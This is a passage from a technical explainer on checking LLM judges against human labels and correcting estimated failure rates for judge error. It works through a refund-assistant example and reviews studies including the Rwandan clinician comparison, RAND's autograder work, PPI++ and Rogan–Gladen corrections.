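| Framing: questions about climate articles | 4 trained | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: sentiment on aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of generated summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 trained | 2 of 6 |
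| CEBaB-S: star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features in skin images | 6 trained | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

In total, the models passed in 25 of 56 attempts. They passed in only 2 of 18 on the three datasets where people graded text from a model (LGBTeen, MT-Bench and SummEval), which are the tasks most like the shop's. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped, and two models then passed on SummEval. Calderon and colleagues report that at least one model passed with some form of prompt on nine of the ten datasets, all except MT-Bench.

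GPT-4o passed on WAX even though it matched the majority label on only 38% of items, and failed on MT-Bench, where it matched 68%. Two crowd workers agreed with each other on just 33% of WAX items, so GPT-4o was about as good there as another crowd worker. The pass doesn't show whether crowd workers are good enough for the job; that has to be decided separately.

The basic test is also unsafe when failures are rare. If 100 refund answers include 3 failures that all three experts caught, a judge that never flags anything ties with each expert on 97 answers and loses on 3. That gap of 0.03 is well within the allowance, so the judge wins against all three experts and passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing for rare failures needs that variant or something similar.

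*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes another restriction of the original test, which requires the same people to label every item. Eleven of the paper's 20 datasets don't meet that requirement. The new test runs many rounds. In each round, it draws items at random with replacement, takes three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's α, the chance-corrected agreement score. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and recalculates α. The judge passes if α falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of rounds. By default, the judge may increase the disagreement between people by at most a tenth, so the margin is smaller when people agree more.

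This version would detect the judge that never flags anything. If the experts unanimously failed three of 100 answers and passed the other 97, the judge's labels would lower α from 1 to about 0.49, and the margin would be zero because the experts never disagreed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used the best of five kinds of prompt. Picking the best prompt on the same data favours the judges slightly. The result depended mostly on the dataset. About 100 items were often enough. They advise against running the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgement for the LLM to preserve.

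### When two verdicts are both reasonable

Each of these comparisons uses one label per person per item, but some outputs don't have one right label. For example, if the policy gives no time, a careful person could pass or fail the "about a week" answer.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of task indeterminacy. An instruction may lack the context a reader needs to work out what the speaker meant, which adding context can fix. It may also use a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype", which needs a better definition.

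*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing people to choose one label for items that could reasonably go either way can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose the shop's staff label 100 answers, of which 60 are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly failures, and 20 could go either way. When staff have to choose, they give the assistant the benefit of the doubt and pass all 20 unclear answers. Judge A gets all 80 clear answers right but fails the unclear ones, so it agrees with the staff on 80%. Judge B gets 10 clear answers wrong but passes the unclear ones, so it agrees on 90%. The shop would choose judge B, even though staff would consider ten of its verdicts unreasonable and none of judge A's, since either verdict was reasonable on the unclear answers.

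The remedy is to have both the people and the judge mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which the paper calls a response set. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out what a forced choice loses. For one item, let $\theta$ list the share of people who would hold each possible response set after careful thought, and $O$ the share who pick each label when they may pick only one:

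$$O = F\,(E\,\theta)$$

The matrix $E$ describes slips of attention, and $F$ describes how people choose when they find more than one label reasonable. Different values of $\theta$ can produce the same $O$. If 30% of people choose "fail", it may be that 30% find only "fail" reasonable. Or perhaps 60% find both labels reasonable and half of those happen to choose "fail". If the shop counts an answer as a failure whenever at least half of its staff would accept "fail" as a verdict, the answer is acceptable in the first case and a failure in the second. (The equation assumes that everyone slips and chooses in the same way, which is a simplification.)

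Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks and found that judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response-set ratings. The difference would be smaller for many teams, and a team with a clear rubric and few borderline outputs might see none.

A low-effort alternative is to add a third option, such as "could be either". The shop then has to decide how to count those answers. If 30 of its 1,005 answers are clear failures and another 20 could be either, the failure rate is 3.0% or 5.0% depending on that decision, against a tolerance of 5%. The managers should settle both the counting rule and the tolerance before they see the count.

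### Clinicians and LLM judges in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians. Community health workers had submitted questions they might ask a clinical adviser, and five LLMs and local clinicians had answered them. The study randomly selected 524 query-response pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. The paper also reports six answers per question and about 3,000 answers in all, so each "pair" seems to be a question with all six answers.

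The clinicians, all general practitioners with three to five years' experience, worked in two groups of three. In each group, two clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm, local context and demographic bias. They scored alone first, then met with the third to discuss any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 pairs that the clinicians couldn't resolve, leaving the 506 reported in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the earlier study that collected the scores. Dropping those pairs probably made the LLM judges' task easier.

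Each judge received the full rubric and four examples of human scores. Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma (a medical model) on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini's odds of giving a higher score were nearly six times the clinicians', while GPT-5's were about a third of theirs.

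Equivalence on a criterion means only that the average scores are close. A judge that scores half the answers too high and the other half too low could meet the standard. On individual answers, agreement between the LLM judges and the clinicians, who knew the setting, was weak, with an average κ of 0.22 per pair. The average was 0.32 for pairs of clinicians, even after their discussions, and 0.53 for pairs of LLM judges.

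Virtually every judge gave virtually every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, but the clinicians did not. Like the judge that passes every refund answer, a judge that scores this way provides no information about how much bias the answers contain.

Combining the judges didn't help much. A jury with equal weights reached equivalence on one criterion, and the best weighted jury reached it on five. Five is probably an overestimate, because Williams and colleagues fitted the weights to the same clinician scores they then compared the jury with.

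The clinicians also had biases. They scored answers by other clinicians higher than answers by LLMs (odds ratio 2.65), a stronger preference than any judge showed for its own model family. This preference may be partly deserved, since local clinicians know which drugs and tests a Rwandan health post has. They slightly preferred longer answers (odds ratio 1.20 for each standard step in length), about as much as GPT-5 did and much less than Gemini did (3.38).

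People still try to use LLM judges because they cost less than clinicians. A clinician's evaluation cost $9.17 per response, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive judge.

These results are worse than those of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria they examined. HealthBench gives the judge narrow yes/no criteria written for each case, such as whether an answer names the right dose. The Rwandan rubric used the same broad 1-to-5 scales for every case, and the judges' prompt contained no Rwandan clinical guidelines. Williams and colleagues say a fuller prompt might narrow the gap. The rubric seems the most likely reason the results differ, although the two studies also used different questions, models and graders.

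*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that its judge closely reproduced physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. The paper recommends such judges for screening and for selecting cases for human review, but warns against taking the result to mean that they are equivalent to physicians.

### Judges in other languages

When Williams and colleagues switched from English to Kinyarwanda, the gap between the judges' scores and the clinicians' widened by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. It narrowed by 0.13 points for GPT-OSS. MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 harsher, so the same adjustment couldn't correct both judges for the change of language.

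Government institutes found the same kind of problem in safety tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test models' safeguards across five categories of harm, and compared an LLM judge's verdicts with human experts' verdicts.

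Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the judge's verdicts differed materially from the experts' in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Models are trained on far more Japanese text than Telugu, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain the differences. A team can't assume that its judge is reliable in a language just because the language is widely used. If the shop opens a Japanese site, it needs Japanese conversations and staff who can label them. It should also report that site's detection rate separately, because a thousand English answers would hide the errors on fifty Japanese ones in a pooled figure.

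### RAND's comparison with expert grades

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, examines how to set up a judge once a team has expert grades to compare it with. The researchers tried five methods with five models on four benchmarks that experts had already graded: school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), biology answers (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA).

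Their measure is the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Benchmark | One rubric, one call | Rubric split into parts | Rubric rewritten by an LLM | Automatically optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
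| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

(The third column combines two methods. For essays and harmful requests, an LLM broke the rubric into weighted criteria. For the other two benchmarks, the judge checked a list of items one at a time.)

Putting the whole rubric into one prompt was always the best method or close to it. Splitting the rubric helped some weaker models, and cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on BioTAQ from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty applying many criteria at once.

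The optimised prompts show why the data for tuning a judge must resemble the data it will grade. Expert grades were scarce, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write synthetic answers aimed at a given grade, had a second model grade them, and kept only the answers where the two grades matched. The software then searched for the prompt with the lowest error on this synthetic set. A team that tested only on synthetic answers would have chosen the resulting prompt, but on the real benchmarks it was often much worse than the plain rubric, probably because it had fitted peculiarities of the synthetic answers. With this prompt, four of the five models had the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8%, which suggests that they were all giving the same grades.

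Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the BioTAQ answers. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much. With only three people per benchmark, this is weak evidence that LLM judges beat non-experts in general, but it is reason enough for a team to hesitate before paying non-experts for reference labels.

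The models were older and none was a reasoning model, so the error rates may well be lower now. A judge that grades the degree of harm correctly could also be marked wrong because of how the human grades were made. Three people had marked each HarmBench response as harmful or not, and the researchers added up the votes to get a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 1 may therefore mean a slightly harmful response, or one that two people thought harmless and one thought harmful.

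### When the human labels are wrong

All of these studies treat human labels as the standard, but people make mistakes. When failures are rare, even a few mistakes badly distort the results. Suppose the shop's assistant really has 30 failures in 1,005 answers, but the staff mislabel 10 of the 975 acceptable answers (about 1%) as failures. A perfect judge would flag only the 30 real failures out of the 40 labelled ones, so its measured detection rate would be 75%.

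The obvious remedy is to use better labellers, meaning people qualified to apply this rubric to these outputs. Someone can be an expert in one part of a subject and not another. The Rwandan clinicians knew local practice, which the models didn't, but a specialist might have known more about a rare disease. The shop's longest-serving employee may know the old refund policy better than the current one. The shop can check whether labellers are qualified by giving them a few practice answers whose correct labels it already knows.

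Mistakes that all the labellers share are harder to find. If three staff members wrongly believe that the 30 days run from the order date, they will agree perfectly and get many deadlines wrong. Neither their agreement nor the Alternative Annotator Test can reveal this. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label. A judge that reads the policy correctly would therefore lose marks wherever the majority is wrong.

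Williams and colleagues raise the same point about medicine. A judge that disagrees with the clinicians may be closer to the truth, but nobody can tell without an independent definition of a correct answer. This limits their study and any other comparison with human opinion. It isn't a reason to side with the judge, though, because a judge's developer could use the same argument to explain away any bad result.

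Outside facts can settle some of these disputes. The shop can calculate every deadline with its old function and compare the results with the staff's labels. It can also plant answers with known errors among the real ones to measure how often the staff and the judge catch them. In medicine, a team could use what later happened to the patient, as in the Rwandan protocol, where panels review referral decisions against follow-up information. Criteria such as tone have no outside fact to check against, so the standard is the considered view of suitable people, and the shop can only make sure that it has asked the right people.

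Labellers may also anchor on a machine's suggestion, meaning that they start from its verdict and don't move far enough away, so they shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. In the table of 1,005 answers, staff and judge disagree on 42. If the staff had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted them on half of those, agreement would have risen to 97.9% with no change in the judge. RAND's researchers had a person review the criteria that an LLM had derived from each rubric, and the reviewer changed nothing. The criteria may have been fine, but we can't tell from this review, because a reviewer who tends to accept what is on the page would also have changed nothing. People can anchor on each other too. In Rwanda, a supervising clinician led each discussion, and the researchers didn't keep the scores from before it, so nobody can tell how far the final scores reflect the supervisors' views.

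The only purpose of a validation set is to provide a second opinion that doesn't depend on the judge. Blind labelling does this, though it takes longer than correcting a machine's labels, which is the usual objection to it. The extra time matters when a team needs thousands of labels to train a model, but a validation set is much smaller.

After the blind labelling, the shop can recheck the 42 disagreements, since some will be the staff's mistakes. A new reviewer should do this without knowing which verdict came from the judge. The reviewer should also recheck answers on which the staff and the judge agreed. Otherwise the recheck can only remove disagreements and raise the judge's score, and any mistakes that the staff and the judge both made will stay in the data.

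## Statistical theory: correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

On the 1,005 answers that both the staff and the judge had graded, the shop's judge caught 90% of the failures and wrongly flagged 4% of the acceptable answers. The shop now draws 10,000 more answers at random from the same assistant, and only the judge grades them. The judge flags 660, or 6.6%. Most of these flags are false alarms, and the shop can estimate how many. Without that correction, the assistant would appear to miss its 5% tolerance, because even the lower confidence bound on the flag rate is about 6.2%.

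### From flagged answers to failures

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the acceptable answers, so the flagged rate $r$ is

$$r = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

Even an assistant that never failed would have 4% of its answers flagged. Each percentage point of real failures adds 0.86 points to that. Solving for $p$ gives the corrected failure rate:

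$$p = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.066-0.04}{0.90-0.04} \approx 0.030$$

The assistant fails on about 3.0% of answers, so the raw 6.6% would have wrongly failed it.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They count a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two error rates. Their "sensitivity" is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes (96% for the shop), and their "specificity" is the detection rate (90%). With 93.4% of answers passed, their formula gives an accuracy of $(0.934+0.90-1)/0.86 \approx 97.0\%$, which is the same result.

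The raw flagged rate is not always a cautious estimate. It overstates the true failure rate when failures are rarer than $\text{FPR}/(\text{FPR}+1-\text{TPR})$, which is 29% for this judge, and understates it when they are more common. For the judge that caught only 40% of failures and raised 24 false alarms, the crossover point is 3.9%. If the assistant failed on 6% of answers, that judge would flag about 4.7%, and the shop would release an assistant that breaks its tolerance.

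### The test in *Noisy but Valid*

The corrected 3.0% is an estimate, because the shop measured the judge's error rates on a limited number of answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test that accounts for this uncertainty. The test assumes that the assistant's failure rate exceeds the tolerance until the evidence shows otherwise.

The first step converts the tolerance $\alpha$ into a flagged rate:

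$$\alpha' = \text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha = 0.04 + 0.86\times 0.05 = 0.083$$

The judge would flag about 8.3% of answers from an assistant that failed exactly 5% of the time. The second step lowers this figure to allow for chance. Let $n_J$ be the number of answers that only the judge graded, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the validation set. With a 5% chance of wrongly passing an assistant at the limit, the threshold is

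$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

The three terms under the root are the uncertainties in the flagged rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The assistant passes if the judge flags less than $c$.

If the staff had labelled only 335 answers, a third as many, and found the same rates, the judge would have caught 9 of 10 failures and wrongly flagged 13 of 325 acceptable answers.

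| | 335 human labels | 1,005 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and acceptable answers | 10 and 325 | 30 and 975 |
| Square root in the formula | 1.17 points | 0.71 points |
| Threshold for the flagged rate | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Verdict when the judge flags 6.6% | Not enough evidence | Pass |

Both columns use the same judge and the same 10,000 verdicts, but the assistant passes only with the larger validation set. With 335 labels, estimating the false-alarm rate accounts for 78% of the variance and the 10,000 verdicts for less than 6%, so grading more answers with the judge would barely change the threshold. If the shop knew both error rates exactly, the threshold would be 7.8%. Feng, Shen and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the power lost by estimating the error rates.

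With the smaller validation set, a single verdict can also change the result. If the judge had caught the tenth failure, the estimated detection rate would be 100% and its term in the formula would be zero. The threshold would then rise to 7.0%, and the assistant would pass.

*Noisy but Valid* proves that the chance of a false pass is at most 5% plus an error that shrinks as the three sample sizes grow. This is weaker than the finite-sample control of false passes claimed in its abstract, and with ten failures the error may not be small. The paper notes that its normal approximation can become inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggests exact bounds as future work.

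Lee and colleagues partly address this by adding one success and one failure to each count from the validation set when they compute their confidence interval. A judge that catches ten out of ten failures then gets a detection rate of 11 in 12, which still has some uncertainty. On the shop's data, their 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.5% to 4.7% with 1,005 labels, and from 0.25% to 6.0% with 335.

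### When the judge makes the evidence weaker

The shop could also have ignored the judge and used the staff's labels alone. Thirty failures in 1,005 answers give an exact upper bound of about 4.0%, so the assistant passes. Ten failures in 335 answers give a bound of 5.01%, slightly above the tolerance.

Feng, Shen and colleagues work out when their test is more likely to pass a good system than the human labels alone. For large samples, the judge helps only if

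$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}\right]$$

At a true failure rate of 3%, the left side is 0.74 for the shop's judge and the right side is 1.49, so the judge doesn't help. It would help if its false-alarm rate were 1%, which would make the figures 0.79 and 0.57. A judge that detects 90% of failures helps only if its false-alarm rate is below about 1.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, even a judge that caught every failure wouldn't help (0.92 against 1.23).

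The paper's formula for the test's power shows how much this matters. These are the chances that an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% passes the 5% tolerance when the judge also grades 10,000 answers:

| Human labels | Labels alone | With judge, FPR 4% | With judge, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 52% | 43% | 78% |
| 1,005 | 95% | 78% | 99% |

The figures in the top row are rough because they are based on a normal approximation with about ten failures. The order of the columns is still clear, and a shop that used 10,000 verdicts from the first judge would be less likely to pass a good assistant than a shop that used none.

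This happens because acceptable answers vastly outnumber failures. Among 10,000 answers, the judge raises about 390 false alarms and catches about 270 failures. The shop has to subtract the false alarms, but it estimates their rate from only 39 cases in the validation set. The error in that estimate alone adds about 0.71 percentage points of uncertainty to the corrected failure rate, while a direct count of 30 failures in 1,005 answers has a standard error of only 0.54 points. Even with a million judge verdicts, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.73 points.

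A judge with 90% detection and 4% false alarms would be good enough for a task where failures are common. If the true failure rate were 20% and the tolerance 25%, the same judge would easily meet the condition, with 0.74 against a required 0.34. The main simulations in *Noisy but Valid* use a tolerance of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test did better than human labels when the judge was good and worse when it was poor, as the theory predicts. Those results can't be applied to a 5% tolerance without redoing the arithmetic.

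Lee and colleagues derive a similar condition by comparing the variances of the two estimates. If a judge is equally accurate on failures and acceptable answers, it needs an accuracy of about 85% when half the outputs fail and 97.3% when 3% do. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Checking a refund deadline is easier than judging a preference, so the shop's judge may be more accurate than these, but the shop's failures are also much rarer, which raises the accuracy it needs.

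### Prediction-powered inference

The test above uses the staff's 1,005 labels only to measure the judge's errors. But the staff labelled a random sample of the assistant's answers, so the 3% they marked as failures is also the best available evidence of the assistant's overall failure rate.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels directly. It starts with the judge's average on the large sample and adds the mean difference between the human and judge verdicts on the validation set. If $Y_j$ is 1 when the staff fail answer $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is 1 when the judge does, and $m$ is the number of answers in the validation set, the estimate is

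$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \hat r + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j-\hat Y_j)$$

The staff failed 30 of the 1,005 answers and the judge failed 66, so the mean difference is $-36/1005$, or −3.6 points. The estimate is $6.6\% - 3.6\% = 3.0\%$, the same as before. PPI doesn't require the judge's error rates, and the judge's errors don't bias the estimate, however frequent they are, as long as the validation set is a random sample of the same kind of answers.

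Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. On the shop's data, PPI is still less precise than the staff's labels alone. Most of its uncertainty comes from the answers on which the judge and the staff disagree, and there are 42 of those but only 30 failures. As a rule of thumb, plain PPI helps only when the judge disagrees with people less often than the system fails.

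PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat r - \hat r_{\text{val}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the failure rate according to the staff, and $\hat r_{\text{val}}$ is the judge's flagged rate on the validation set. With $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula is ordinary PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is about 0.37 for the shop, which gives

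$$2.99\% + 0.37\times(6.60\%-6.57\%) \approx 3.0\%$$

All the estimates nearly agree, but their precision differs:

| Method, with 1,005 human labels | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0% | 0.54 points | 3.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.0% | 0.79 points | 4.3% |
| PPI | 3.0% | 0.68 points | 4.1% |
| PPI++ | 3.0% | 0.44 points | 3.7% |

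(These bounds use the normal approximation, so the first is slightly lower than the exact 4.0%.)

With PPI++, the shop can use the judge's verdicts to get as much precision from 1,005 human labels as about 1,470 would give on their own. So the condition in *Noisy but Valid* can show that a judge adds nothing to that paper's test, but it can't show that the judge's verdicts contain no information.

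A more intuitive method gives almost the same result. In the validation set, 27 of the 66 answers the judge flagged were failures, as were 3 of the 939 it passed. Applying these shares to the 10,000 answers gives about 270 failures among the 660 flagged and about 30 among the 9,340 passed, or 300 in all. Chen and colleagues show that this method is as precise as possible for pass/fail verdicts in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight matches that precision.

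In their simulations, with 2,000 outputs and judges that were 60% to 80% accurate, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. For the worst judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The simulated failure rates started at 10%, so the results don't cover failures as rare as the shop's.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of each set, about 40 to 50 choices, as the human labels. In some cases, none of the nominal 90% intervals computed from raw judge verdicts across 1,000 random splits contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, but 45 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25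 wide. The judges were weak, with TPR − FPR between 0.14 and 0.46, and PPI++ seems to have kept their errors from distorting the result while gaining little precision from their verdicts.

Feng, Shen and colleagues likewise found that PPI methods usually had more power than their own test. They defend their test by saying that it shows the user what is wrong with the judge. This is a fair reason to report the two error rates, but the shop can do that and still base its decision on PPI++.

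### Which answers people should label

Human labels are the expensive part, so it matters which answers get them. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first (for example, ten answers of each kind) and then choosing how many failures and acceptable answers to collect. In terms of failures, their rule is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0}\approx\frac{r}{1-r}\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}}$$

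With the shop's figures, the rule gives a sample of about 101 failures and 904 acceptable answers, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 46 and 959. They differ because the rule uses the flagged rate in place of the true failure rate. This works when few flags are false, but most of the shop's flags are false. The difference hardly matters, since both designs and the original random sample give a standard error of about 0.8 points. An even split would raise it to 1.03 points because it would include too few acceptable answers to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

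The shop would gain much more by choosing answers according to the judge's verdict. About 41% of flagged answers are failures, so a label on one of them is informative, while nearly every passed answer is acceptable. The staff could label a random 383 of the 660 flagged answers and a random 622 of the 9,340 passed ones. The shop would then estimate the failure share in each group and weight the groups by their sizes:

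$$\hat p = 0.066\,\hat p_{\text{flagged}} + 0.934\,\hat p_{\text{passed}}$$

With the same 1,005 labels, the standard error falls from 0.44 points to about 0.29. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that allows the chance of labelling an answer to depend on the judge's verdict in this way.

The weights are essential because pooling the 1,005 labels as though they were a random sample would give a failure rate of about 16%. The staff must also label enough passed answers to estimate how many failures the judge missed. They should expect only about two failures among the 622 passed answers, so it would be sensible to calculate an exact upper bound on the failure rate in that group.

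### Limits on the judge's error rates

A statistician can also estimate the failure rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, choosing the three values that make all the observed verdicts most probable. Chen and colleagues show that this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. With few human labels, though, it can produce implausible error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the search to error rates that the validation set makes plausible. Let $n_{ab}$ count the validation answers to which the staff gave verdict $a$ and the judge verdict $b$, where 1 means failure. Let $\tilde n_1$ and $\tilde n_0$ count the flagged and passed answers in the large sample. The quantity to maximise is

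$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(p\,\text{TPR}) + n_{10}\log\bigl(p(1-\text{TPR})\bigr)\\ &+ n_{01}\log\bigl((1-p)\,\text{FPR}\bigr) + n_{00}\log\bigl((1-p)(1-\text{FPR})\bigr)\\ &+ \tilde n_1\log r + \tilde n_0\log(1-r)\end{aligned}$$

where $r$ is the flagged rate from the first formula. By default, TPR and FPR must stay inside 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain each rate with 75% probability given the human labels and a flat starting assumption. For the shop, these are about 81–94% for detection and 3.4–4.8% for false alarms. The unrestricted solution already lies inside both ranges, so the limits change nothing and the estimate stays at 3.0%. They matter when labels are scarce or when the two samples disagree.

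The limits can bias the estimate if the true error rates lie outside them. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, this bias depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. At a failure rate of 3%, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes about 32 times (97/3) as much bias as an equal error in the detection rate. The simple correction has the same weakness. If the shop's true false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 4%, the corrected failure rate would be 4.1% instead of 3.0%, whereas a one-point error in the detection rate would change it by less than 0.04 points.

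The limits reduced the mean squared error on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers by up to about 9% compared with the best unrestricted methods, about the same improvement as roughly 10% more human labels would give. Splitting the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

Shen and colleagues prove their results for error rates fixed at single values, not for ranges. Their theory also doesn't cover the method's use of the same labels to set the ranges and compute the likelihood. A tolerance test needs an upper bound that holds as often as claimed, and a lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee one. The method looks promising for estimating a failure rate from few labels, but the guarantee for PPI++ is better understood.

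### Whether the error rates carry over to new data

So far, the validation set and the 10,000 answers have come from the same assistant and the same traffic. The shop would like to reuse the 1,005 labels next month, and some methods work much better than others with reused labels.

Suppose a new product line brings harder questions and the failure rate doubles to 6%, while the judge still catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable answers. The judge now flags about 9.2% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the correct 6.0%. PPI subtracts the old 3.6-point difference between the judge's flag rate and the human failure rate, and gets 5.6%. PPI++ was the most precise of the three on matching data, but it has by far the largest error here because it gives most of the weight to the old human labels. It estimates 3.9%, with an upper bound of about 4.7%, so the assistant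 passes even though its true failure rate exceeds the tolerance.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. It assumes only that the judge's error rates on failures and on acceptable answers are unchanged, even if the proportion of failures changes. PPI assumes that the average difference between human and judge verdicts is unchanged, which is usually false if the failure rate has changed. The same problem arises if the shop deliberately adds failures to the validation set. With 100 failures and 100 acceptable answers, and no weights to correct for the added failures, PPI would estimate the shop's original failure rate at 9.6% instead of 3.0%.

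The weaker assumption can fail too. A judge's detection rate depends on which failures occur, and the controlled experiments on length and formatting suggest that its false-alarm rate can depend on how the assistant writes. Suppose the engineers give the assistant's answers a neater layout. The judge's false-alarm rate falls to 2%, but it now catches only 70% of failures, and the true failure rate rises to 6%. The judge flags 6.1% of answers, which is below the 7.1% threshold, and correcting with the old error rates gives a failure rate of 2.4%. The assistant passes with a better score than before, even though its true failure rate has doubled.

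Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found changes of this kind between real models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler summarises a judge's performance with Youden's $J$, which equals TPR − FPR whether "positive" means a failure or a correct answer. $J$ is 0 for a judge that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

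| Subject and judge | $J$ on Gemma 3's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

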